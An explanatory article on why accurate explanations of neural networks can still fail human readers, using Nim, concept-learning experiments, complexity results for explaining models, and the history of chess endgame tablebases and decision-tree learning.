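# Why neural network explanations are hard for humans to grasp: rule complexity and machine-invented concepts

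## What are the two ways an explanation of a neural network can fail a reader?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Networks now play chess and Go better than any human. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such programs, can sometimes extract a correct account of part of what a network does. Even a correct account may fail to help its reader, either because it is too long or intricate to use or because it rests on a concept the reader does not have. The game of Nim shows both problems on a small scale.

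### A table and a rule for Nim

Two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three heaps of 0 to 7 counters each, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions, counting different orders of the heaps separately. In 64 of these, the player to move loses against correct play. A list of the 64 is a complete account of the game at this size, because a player who has it only needs to move to a listed position whenever possible.

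Sorting the heaps by size shortens the list to 15 entries, most of them easy to remember. One is the empty table, seven are pairs of equal heaps, and the other seven are 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-7 and 3-5-6. A patient person could memorize those seven triples, but the number of triples grows quickly with heap size. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, printed 35 for heaps of up to 15 counters. His formula for the number of triples with heaps smaller than 2ⁿ, (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1)/3, gives 651 for heaps of up to 63.

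Bouton also found the shortcut. Write the heaps in binary, one under the other, and add each column without carrying, so that 1 and 1 make 0. The result is the nim-sum, and the player to move loses exactly when the nim-sum is zero. Here is the check on 3, 5 and 6:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column holds two 1s, so the position is lost for the player to move. If that player takes two counters from the heap of five, leaving 3, 3 and 6, the opponent removes the heap of six and then copies each move in the other heap.

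The proof is short. A move changes only one heap, so it changes at least one binary digit in that heap while the rest of that digit's column stays the same. A player who faces a nim-sum of zero therefore cannot leave zero. From any other nim-sum, a player can always leave zero by finding the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, picking a heap with a 1 there, changing that 1 to a 0, and setting the digits to its right so that every column has an even number of 1s. This move is legal because the lost 1 is worth more than all the digits to its right combined, so the heap shrinks. The empty table has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero is the one who empties the table.

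A person given the list of 64 has every answer but no rule she could remember during a game. The sentence "the player to move loses when the nim-sum is zero" can be memorised in seconds, but someone who has never met the term "nim-sum" still could not use it to choose a move.

### Length and unfamiliar concepts

The list fails because of explanation complexity, which is how much a person must store and compute to use an explanation. Complexity grows with the explanation's length, the number of conditions, and the number of steps needed to apply them. Human working memory is small, so people reach their limit quickly. The sentence about the nim-sum is very short, but it fails readers who lack the vocabulary to understand it.

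Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same two faults in a medical model. The model predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by adding up 56 terms, each a plot for one feature, such as age, or a pair of features. A doctor can read any single plot, but users who do not know what a term means will not understand the model, and too many terms will overwhelm them even if they know every one. Pairs can add many terms, since 10 features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950.

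One of those plots shows what a reader gains when an explanation has neither fault. In it, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which any physician would find backwards. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that asthma patients had typically been receiving timely and aggressive treatment. Uncorrected, the model would have underestimated the risk to an asthmatic who had not received such treatment. A physician can object to the curve because it is labeled "asthma", but would have no reason to object to the same curve for an unnamed quantity inside a neural network.

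Deep networks usually have both faults. A full trace of one prediction runs through millions of operations, and any shorter version loses some accuracy. The intermediate quantities in the trace also have no agreed meaning, which Weld and Bansal say is why such networks are inscrutable.

Accurate explanations can have both of these faults, but an explanation can also be brief, familiar and wrong. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim describes a 2018 result about saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which pixels of an image mattered to a network's decision. Kim and her co-workers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, yet the maps looked virtually the same as before. A reader can therefore understand such a map easily without learning anything about the network.

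Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes the opacity that comes from machine-learning methods and their scale from two other obstacles, corporate or state secrecy and technical illiteracy. Publishing a network's weights ends the secrecy, and a course in programming and linear algebra deals with the illiteracy, but neither shortens a trace of millions of steps or explains what an unnamed quantity stands for. Nim is an imperfect model here because any mathematician could teach the man what a nim-sum is, while there may be no one who can explain a concept that first arose inside a network during training.

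### What counts as understanding

Understanding a system can mean predicting what it will do, explaining why it does so, or applying what it has learned in one's own play or work. In Nim, a person can do one of these without being able to do the others. The woman with the list can predict every result for heaps of up to seven counters, but she can't explain why 3-5-6 is lost, and the list doesn't help her when a heap holds nine. Somebody who has memorized the rule of counting the 1s in each column can handle heaps of any size, but needs the proof to understand why the rule works.

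Prediction is the easiest of these to test, and its technical name is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses the word for transparency of the entire model, as opposed to its separate parts or the algorithm that trained it. The meaning has hardly changed in ten years. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. An explanation is simulatable if a person who has it can predict what the system will do on a new case.

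There is no standard test for simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. Complexity matters a great deal on either measure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats it as the dominant factor in simulatability, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that even simple rules don't help if there are too many to work through mentally.

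Weld and Bansal think simulation is the wrong standard. They would rather ask whether a person can answer "what if" questions by predicting how a change in one feature would change the output. Anyone who can simulate a model can do this, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a program might judge whether a review is favourable by adding up a weight for each of several thousand words. Nobody could do the sum mentally, but a reader can tell from a single word's weight what deleting that word would do. This easier standard is sensible for models that add things up, but it doesn't help in Nim, where the effect of adding a counter to one heap depends on all the other heaps, so no heap has a weight of its own.

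### Inside a game-playing network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of that input.

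A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah gives examples from networks that classify images, such as detectors for cars, curves, edges and floppy ears. In the easiest case, a feature occupies one unit, but often it corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a particular weighted mixture of many units. Olah remarks in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people cannot write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network to do it. Because nobody specifies the features in advance, there are no programmer's notes explaining what a unit is for.

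Most of the evidence on machine concepts comes from chess and Go. Chess players try to checkmate the opposing king, which means attacking it so that it cannot escape. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned at first from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started with just the rules and learned by playing only against itself (self-play).

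AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The value output is one number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. A tree search then looks ahead through possible moves and replies. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many simulations from the current position. In a common form of the method, each simulation follows at every step the move *a* with the highest

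Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average value found so far after playing *a* in position *s*, P is the policy's probability for *a*, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried *a*, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A move that the policy favours gets early attention; as the visits pile up, the average value counts for more. In training, the policy learns to match the visit counts from the search, and the value output learns to predict the results of the games.

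In a chess position from Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, White can force mate in two moves by giving up the queen. The policy of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, put 61% on a knight move and only 16% on the queen sacrifice. The network's value output favoured the sacrifice, giving it a 79% chance of winning against 36% for the knight move. The search switched to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the mate after 15. An explanation of the network alone would not show why the program plays the sacrifice. Weld and Bansal expected systems of this kind to be especially hard to explain, because their complexity comes from the interaction between the search and the learned model.

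### What people have and what machines have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, depict the vocabulary problem as two overlapping circles. H contains human concepts, knowledge and the abilities that come with them, and M contains the machine's. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, while H−M is what only people have and M−H is what only the machine has. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains only information useful for some task.

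Kim, who co-wrote the paper, explains the circles using two people instead of a person and a machine. The Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic attachment, stronger than liking but weaker than love, that takes time to grow. A foreigner can learn that definition in a moment, but Kim says that grasping the idea properly requires hearing a good deal about Korean culture.

An explanation can be long even when all its concepts are in M∩H and so familiar to people. A machine-unique concept, one in M−H, causes a different kind of difficulty, though the border is less sharp than the circles make it look. Schut and colleagues count as superhuman knowledge both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge. And a nim-sum can always be explained as counting 1s in columns, which takes longer but uses only words that most people know. Whether a reader is missing a concept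 or only facing a long rule can therefore depend on how the explanation is written.

The nim-sum is in H−M, at least for some programs. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style networks on Nim with five, six and seven heaps and checked them against Bouton's rule. The value output learned to distinguish won from lost positions about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and near 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. Even the 90% is weak evidence of a rule, because the five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, few enough to learn piecemeal. Zhou and Riis conclude that self-play taught their programs little beyond rote memory of positions that came up often, which amounts to something like part of the table. They attribute this to the kind of function involved. If one small part of a Nim position is covered, the rest gives no hint of who is winning, whereas a player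 can still learn something from half a chessboard.

The seven-heap program nevertheless improved for a time against its own earlier versions. Riis concludes in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that impressive performance does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, compares a network that receives only the current position with one that also receives the previous position. The network with two positions can learn a local rule for restoring a zero nim-sum from the change it observes, while the network with one position tends to stay near chance. H−M therefore depends on the program and its input, and changing the input can move a concept out of H−M.

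Schut and colleagues' main example of M−H is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators. Some researchers suspect that people could never learn part of M−H, though this is disputed. It is much harder to show that a concept belongs to M−H than to H−M. Zhou and Riis could check their networks against a theorem, but there is nothing equivalent for a concept that no person has yet stated. Schut and colleagues chose chess because it offers partial substitutes. Centuries of recorded games give a fair estimate of H, Elo ratings measure the strength of both people and programs, and the world's strongest players can be tested.

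## How complicated a rule can a person follow?

People use working memory to apply a rule mentally. It holds information for a few seconds while they use it. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once. After reviewing later experiments, Nelson Cowan put the number nearer four in 2001 for people who cannot rehearse or regroup the items. Both were counting chunks, which are units a person already knows, and one chunk can contain a lot. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping helps little if the reader has never heard of the three agencies.

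Chunking makes it hard to say how long a rule can be. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early program that learned chess endgame strategies and limited each definition to seven, plus or minus two, clauses. Its designers based that number on the supposed limit of short-term memory. But a clause is one chunk only for a reader who already grasps it as a unit. In Nim, "leave a nim-sum of zero" is one chunk for a practised player, while a beginner has to keep track of three columns and the count in each.

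### The shortest formula for a category

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) is a study of why some categories are harder to learn than others. Subjects looked at pictures of "amoebas" and had to learn which ones belonged to a given species. The amoebas differed in simple two-valued features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei (Chater, 2000, *The logic of human learning*). Each species was a Boolean category, one that a formula can define using only "and", "or" and "not". Its Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest such formula, counted here in feature terms.

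Suppose that amoebas are large or small, dark or light, and round or oval, which gives eight kinds. Here are three possible species, each with four of the eight kinds as members:

| Species | Shortest formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | large | 1 |
| B | (large and dark) or (small and light) | 4 |
| C | (large and ((dark and round) or (light and oval))) or (small and ((dark and oval) or (light and round))) | 10 |

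Listing four members with three features each takes 12 terms. The formula for species A takes one term and the formula for species C takes 10, so a learner of C might as well memorize the list.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested categories of these forms in 1961, and people found the form of species A easiest and that of species C hardest. Feldman extended the test to all categories with three or four features and two to four members, and Boolean complexity predicted difficulty well across this larger set. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) consider this work the high point of attempts to predict difficulty from the form of a rule.

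The result was not obvious. Feldman points out in a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, that most theories of the time held that people store examples and compare new cases with them, without forming any summary. Chater wondered how far the finding would extend beyond Boolean categories. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) began to test this with two-dimensional categories, some of them highly irregular, and description length again gave a good account of how well people learned.

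Species C also has a much shorter description. Its members are the amoebas with an odd number of the properties large, dark and round, which is the same test a Nim player applies to a column of 1s. Boolean complexity doesn't reflect this shorter description because its formulas have no word for "odd". The people in these experiments knew the word but still found such categories hard, presumably because nothing prompted them to count. They had to discover the rule from examples, whereas someone who reads an explanation is given the rule.

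### Following a rule that someone else wrote

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people the rule outright. They recruited 600 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Lage and colleagues, largely the same team, later recruited another 900. The rules were about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning program. For example, one line might recommend fruit and grains for a windy weekend, and another might define "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news.

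In the earlier study, participants judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues kept this task and added two others. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the "what if" task, they judged whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation agreed with the rules.

Both studies varied the number of lines from two to ten. They also varied the number of terms in each line's result, how often the same condition recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. Each new concept either had a name and a line defining it, or appeared as a full phrase wherever the rules needed it. Regressions on the response times for correct answers estimate what each change cost, in seconds:

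| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, meals / medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals / medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in the result | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

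After correction for the number of tests, most of the estimated effects of terms and repetitions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, as was one of Lage and colleagues' two estimates for lines. New concepts clearly made rules harder to follow in both studies, for meals and for medicines.

Both teams expected names to help, but the names slowed people down. This need not contradict the finding that chunking helps memory, because participants had no chance to turn the names into chunks. Every question had a different alien with different rules, and in the later study each name appeared only twice after its definition, so using it saved little reading. Participants also needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas they could skip most of the extra lines. Part of the slowdown attributed to new concepts must therefore come from the extra reasoning steps, which familiar concepts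 would also have required.

None of these changes made people much less accurate. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any of them on the share of correct answers. The two clearest trends in the earlier study were both in the medicine version, where accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder material sometimes pushes people into slower, more careful thinking.

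The researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed. They dropped anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the earlier study and 367 of the 900 in the later one. The results therefore come from people who could already do the task and had time to do it. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits.

The kind of question mattered more for accuracy. In the experiment on explanation length, "what if" questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. Weld and Bansal had proposed the "what if" standard as the easier one, but it was harder here, probably because a person has to work through rules like these twice, once for the original case and once for the changed one. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from the scoring, because simulation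 questions had several acceptable answers and "what if" questions had only one.

### When people can see the model but miss its mistake

A person who can follow a model may still fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices using a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds the results. One version used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight inputs. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight inputs for each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

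In the first experiment, 998 of the 1,250 participants had a model to help them. They guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even those who saw none. Most people can't do eight multiplications and keep a running total in their heads, and the display may have distracted them from the rough guess they would otherwise have made.

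Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. People followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

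The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, and also that people who had just simulated the inflated price stayed close to it. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the simulation step. Visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the mistake, but the difference was no longer significant when people were warned about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that the coefficients had distracted them.

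The researchers had used the coefficients to find the model's weak spot and design the strange apartment. Transparency therefore helped people looking for a flaw but hindered people estimating prices. All the participants were laypeople working online, and a property valuer might well have noticed the third bathroom with or without the coefficients.

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, put people under time pressure. Their task was to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not, using three yes-or-no facts. One group learned a short decision tree:

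1. If the vehicle has several occupants, treat it as not hostile.
2. Otherwise, if it does not slow down or stop, treat it as hostile.
3. Otherwise, treat it as hostile only if there is some other sign of a threat.

A second group learned a complete tree, in which people answer all three questions every time, and a third learned a table of all eight combinations. All three versions classify every vehicle the same way. People learned the short tree fastest, applied it most accurately under time pressure and remembered it best in a later surprise test. The differences were large. Results with the short tree also depended less on people's skill with numbers, at least in the memory test.

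By Feldman's measure, the rule needs only three terms, since a vehicle is hostile if its driver is alone and it either fails to stop or shows another sign of a threat. The table uses 24 separate facts to convey the same rule. The way the rule was written, rather than the rule itself, overloaded people, and here the extra complexity did reduce accuracy, as Lage and colleagues had expected for people short of time.

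### Short programs that take too long to run

Boolean complexity depends on a fixed vocabulary of "and", "or" and "not". A more general measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Bouton's 651 losing triples for Nim heaps of up to 63 have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a few lines of code can run through the possible triples and print those with a nim-sum of zero. The shortest program that prints a list of 651 random triples is about as long as the list itself.

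The choice of programming language still affects the length of the shortest program, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator in front. The translator's length is negligible for a very long list. But it may exceed the length of a rule short enough to remember, so the choice of vocabulary matters a great deal for a human reader. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers work with restricted languages, as Feldman did.

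Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the calculation. A table of the best move in every position would make moves easy to look up, but it would be impossible to store. The computer scientist Donald Michie used the term human window for programs that need no more memory or calculation than a person can manage, and Ai and colleagues formalized the idea as a cognitive window, with a limit on each.

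### Computing an explanation and reading it

Researchers have also studied how much computation it takes to produce an explanation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared decision diagrams, linear models and multilayer networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Decision diagrams generalize decision trees by letting branches rejoin. Linear models output yes when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, and multilayer networks pass their inputs through several layers of units.

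The checkpoint rule can illustrate the questions they studied. When a lone driver does not stop and shows no other sign of a threat, the rule classifies the vehicle as hostile.

- The smallest change that reverses the answer is one fact. Either adding a passenger or having the vehicle stop would do it.
- A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the answer whatever the other facts are. The smallest one here has two facts, "alone" and "does not stop".
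- Counting completions means fixing some facts and counting how many combinations of the rest give a yes. With the driver alone, three of the four remaining combinations are hostile.

With three inputs, a person can answer all of these by inspection. Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty grows as models get larger:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
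|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most *k* inputs that reverses the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* inputs? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder than those.

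In a linear model, the smallest change that flips the answer is easy to find because each input's effect is independent of the others. A computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current answer and flip them from the top until the answer changes. This ranking doesn't work for a multilayer network because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues show that these networks can imitate any Boolean formula, so answering questions about a network can be as hard as answering questions about formulas in general.

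The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models, although it does not rank trees against linear models. Exact counting is hard for linear models, but a computer can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, it cannot do this for networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found a similar gap between networks and simpler models for questions about how much of an input could change without affecting the answer.

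Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty to show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Their proof restricts the precision of the weights and relies on an unproven assumption about that scale.

These results concern how hard it is to find an explanation, which can be very different from how hard it is to read one. A computer might need an enormous search to establish that a network classified a vehicle as hostile because the driver was alone and did not stop, but a soldier can read that reason in a second. Conversely, a computer can quickly find the smallest input change that would alter the output of a decision diagram with a million connections, though no person could take in the whole diagram. Most people could not simulate even the eight-input apartment model, which belongs to the class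 where finding that change is easy for a computer.

The results also describe the worst case as models grow without limit. Human working memory stays the same size, and any particular network may be easier than the worst one. Barceló and colleagues offer their ranking as a formal stand-in for human understanding, not a measurement of it, and the ranking agrees with much of what people already believed about these models.

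Their analysis is relevant to whether a reader can check an explanation. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs and a sufficient reason fixes ten of them. The other 90 can take about 10²⁷ combinations, and the reason is false if any one of these changes the network's output. No known method avoids a search on that scale for every network, so the reader may have to trust whoever computed the reason, even if it is easy to understand.

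## What happened when chess endgames were solved completely?

Checking an explanation is much easier in a small chess endgame, because a computer can go through every position. A tablebase is a file that gives the correct result, with best play by both sides, for every position with up to a fixed number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases to grade human moves, since neither people nor programs can calculate the true result for most other chess positions. Anyone who proposes a rule for a small endgame can use the tablebase to check whether it is correct, but a person may still be unable to apply a correct rule.

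### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds the table by starting with finished games and working back. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes a standard method for an ending that White is trying to win:

1. Find every position where it is Black's turn and Black has already lost, and mark it as lost in zero moves.
2. For every other position where it is Black's turn, count Black's legal moves.
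3. Step back from each lost position to the positions White could have come from. Mark these as won, because White needs only one good move.
4. Step back from each newly won position to the positions Black could have come from, and take one off the count for each. When a count reaches zero, all of Black's moves lose, so mark that position as lost.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing new turns up. White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked.

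Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). In the endgame of king and rook against king, a black king on a8 is in checkmate when White's king is on b6 and rook is on c8. One move earlier, the rook was on c1 and White was about to win. One move before that, Black's king was on b8. Its only legal move was to a8, which loses, so the count of Black's moves not yet known to lose drops from one to zero and the position is lost.

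If the rook is on h1 instead, Black's king can move to a8, which still allows checkmate, or to c8. The count drops only from two to one, and the program leaves the position unmarked until it finds that c8 also loses.

Working backwards takes far less calculation than searching forward. For king and pawn against king, Shapiro counted about 200,000 positions and a longest win of 38 half-moves (one player's turn each), so the program needs roughly 7.6 million look-ups. Searching forward with eight choices at each turn would take more than 8³⁸ steps, or about 2 × 10³⁴, for each position.

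A player with the finished table can play perfectly by looking up the position each legal move would lead to. The winning side picks the shortest win, and the losing side picks the longest defence. This definition of perfect play ignores the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) also leaves the rule out to keep the calculation simple.

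The table holds no plans. An entry might record that White wins in 31 moves, but not why, because the calculation never produced a reason. The moves may not suggest one either. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that correct lines in the endgame are sometimes highly artificial, with counter-intuitive moves.

### Experts against the table

In 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table covering four million positions of king and queen against king and rook to a conference in Toronto. The side with the queen wins from all but a few special starting positions, and masters ordinarily expect to win with it. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) describe how Thompson's program defended with the rook against Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. The program always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest. Every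 position the two masters faced was a win for them, but neither could beat the program in many attempts.

The main rule players learn about this ending is that the defender must keep the king and rook together, but the program repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table." The rule was a good guide to how people defend, but it had left the two players unprepared for a defence that relied on the exceptions.

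Niblett distinguishes a correct strategy, which never lets a win slip to a draw or a draw to a loss, from an optimal one, which also wins in the fewest moves. He found that human play in endings like this is almost never optimal and is often incorrect. A person could reasonably hope to play correctly without playing optimally.

Experts could also be wrong about whether an ending was winnable. *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), by the endgame scholar John Roycroft, concerns two bishops against a knight, an ending that players had long thought was generally drawn. A table of some 250 million positions overturned that view, and the longest win in it took 66 moves.

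### The human window

Michie and Johnston place game-playing programs on a scale from look-up, which needs a vast memory and almost no calculation, to look-ahead, which needs the reverse.

People are poorly equipped to use either a complete lookup table or a large search tree. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person needs about two seconds to recall an item from long-term memory and can make about 18 simple mental discriminations per second, though these figures could be off by perhaps 50%. At two seconds per entry, going once through the four million entries of Thompson's table would take three months without sleep. Working through a tree of a million positions, at one discrimination each, would take more than 15 hours.

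The human window is the narrow band between the two extremes, where a person could manage both the memory and the calculation. Programs outside it also produce explanations that are accurate but unhelpful. A look-up program can offer only its stored answer, while a look-ahead program can print its entire tree, which no one could take in.

Besides the window's limits on quantity, Michie and Johnston want the program to hold its knowledge in concepts that its users already have. Berliner and Day would have been satisfied with goals and themes, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

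Michie and Johnston expected understandable programs to perform worse, but thought the loss was worth accepting because computers were getting cheaper and people's time was not. Experiments in Edinburgh, where Michie worked, made it possible to measure that loss.

### Correct trees that nobody could read

A table can be compressed into a much shorter rule if the positions have enough in common. Ross Quinlan's 1979 program ID3 does this by learning a decision tree. A person first chooses features, such as whether the white king is on the edge. ID3 then receives positions described by those features, together with their results, and determines which features to test and in what order.

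It chooses each question by how much uncertainty the answer removes. If a proportion *p* of the positions are won, the uncertainty is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This uncertainty is 1 bit when half the positions are won and 0 when all of them are. ID3 picks the question that leaves the lowest average uncertainty, then does the same within each group of positions that the answers create. It first builds a tree from a small sample, tests it on the remaining positions, adds some of the positions it got wrong to the sample and builds a new tree.

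When two positions have identical features but different results, no decision tree can separate them, so a person has to correct a faulty example or change the features. ID3 can therefore combine the concepts people give it in new ways, but it cannot add a missing one.

Quinlan applied ID3 to the rook-against-knight endgame. Shapiro credits him with rules that ran five times as efficiently as the best ones written by people. But Michie reported that chess experts could not understand an ID3 endgame tree, even though it was correct and fast.

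Shapiro ran into the same problem in a different ending. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion to a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Using 36 features, he generated 50 decision trees that classified every position correctly. They averaged about 96 nodes, and he judged them much harder to understand than a version organised by a chess expert.

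The features came from chess players' descriptions, so strange vocabulary can't be the main reason ID3's output was hard to understand. ID3 ordered familiar questions to reduce uncertainty quickly, regardless of whether consecutive questions belonged to the same idea. Shapiro also found that the examples ID3 selected meant little to an expert.

### Putting the expert's ideas back

Shapiro and Niblett's remedy was structured induction, in which an expert breaks the problem into smaller ones before the program learns anything. The expert names the main considerations and keeps dividing any that are too complicated for a programmer to code directly. ID3 then learns a small tree for each part, starting at the bottom, and each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above. The expert supplies all the intermediate concepts, though later programs invented their own.

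For the pawn on a7, the method produced nine small trees on four levels. At the top, White wins if the rook can be captured safely. Otherwise, White wins only if all three of these are false:

- A black piece controls the promotion square.
- Something delays the pawn's promotion.
- Black has a good delayed threat of a skewer, an attack on the king that exposes a piece behind it when the king moves.

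"Something delays the pawn's promotion" has its own tree, which checks for five causes, including White's king being in check or standing on the promotion square. A player can read the top rule without knowing how the program recognises a delay, then go down a level when that matters. Lage and colleagues' participants had lost time on named concepts that were new to them in each question, whereas a chess player already knows what a skewer is.

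Most of the small trees have the same form as the short checkpoint tree, where each question either gives the answer or leads to the next question. Shapiro concluded that people can process trees of this kind with up to about seven tests.

He saved the rules at the end of each of four stages of development and, once the last was finished, checked all four versions against every legal position:

| Stage | Examples supplied so far | Positions classified wrongly, of 209,718 |
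|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The first stage took four weeks, and nobody on the team was a specialist in the ending. The chess master Danny Kopec helped with the other stages, which took six more weeks. Shapiro had no table for this ending until stage 4 was over, so these figures are a fair test of rules people built from their own examples. He then corrected all 15 remaining mistakes in under two hours, because the program could print the chain of conditions behind each wrong answer.

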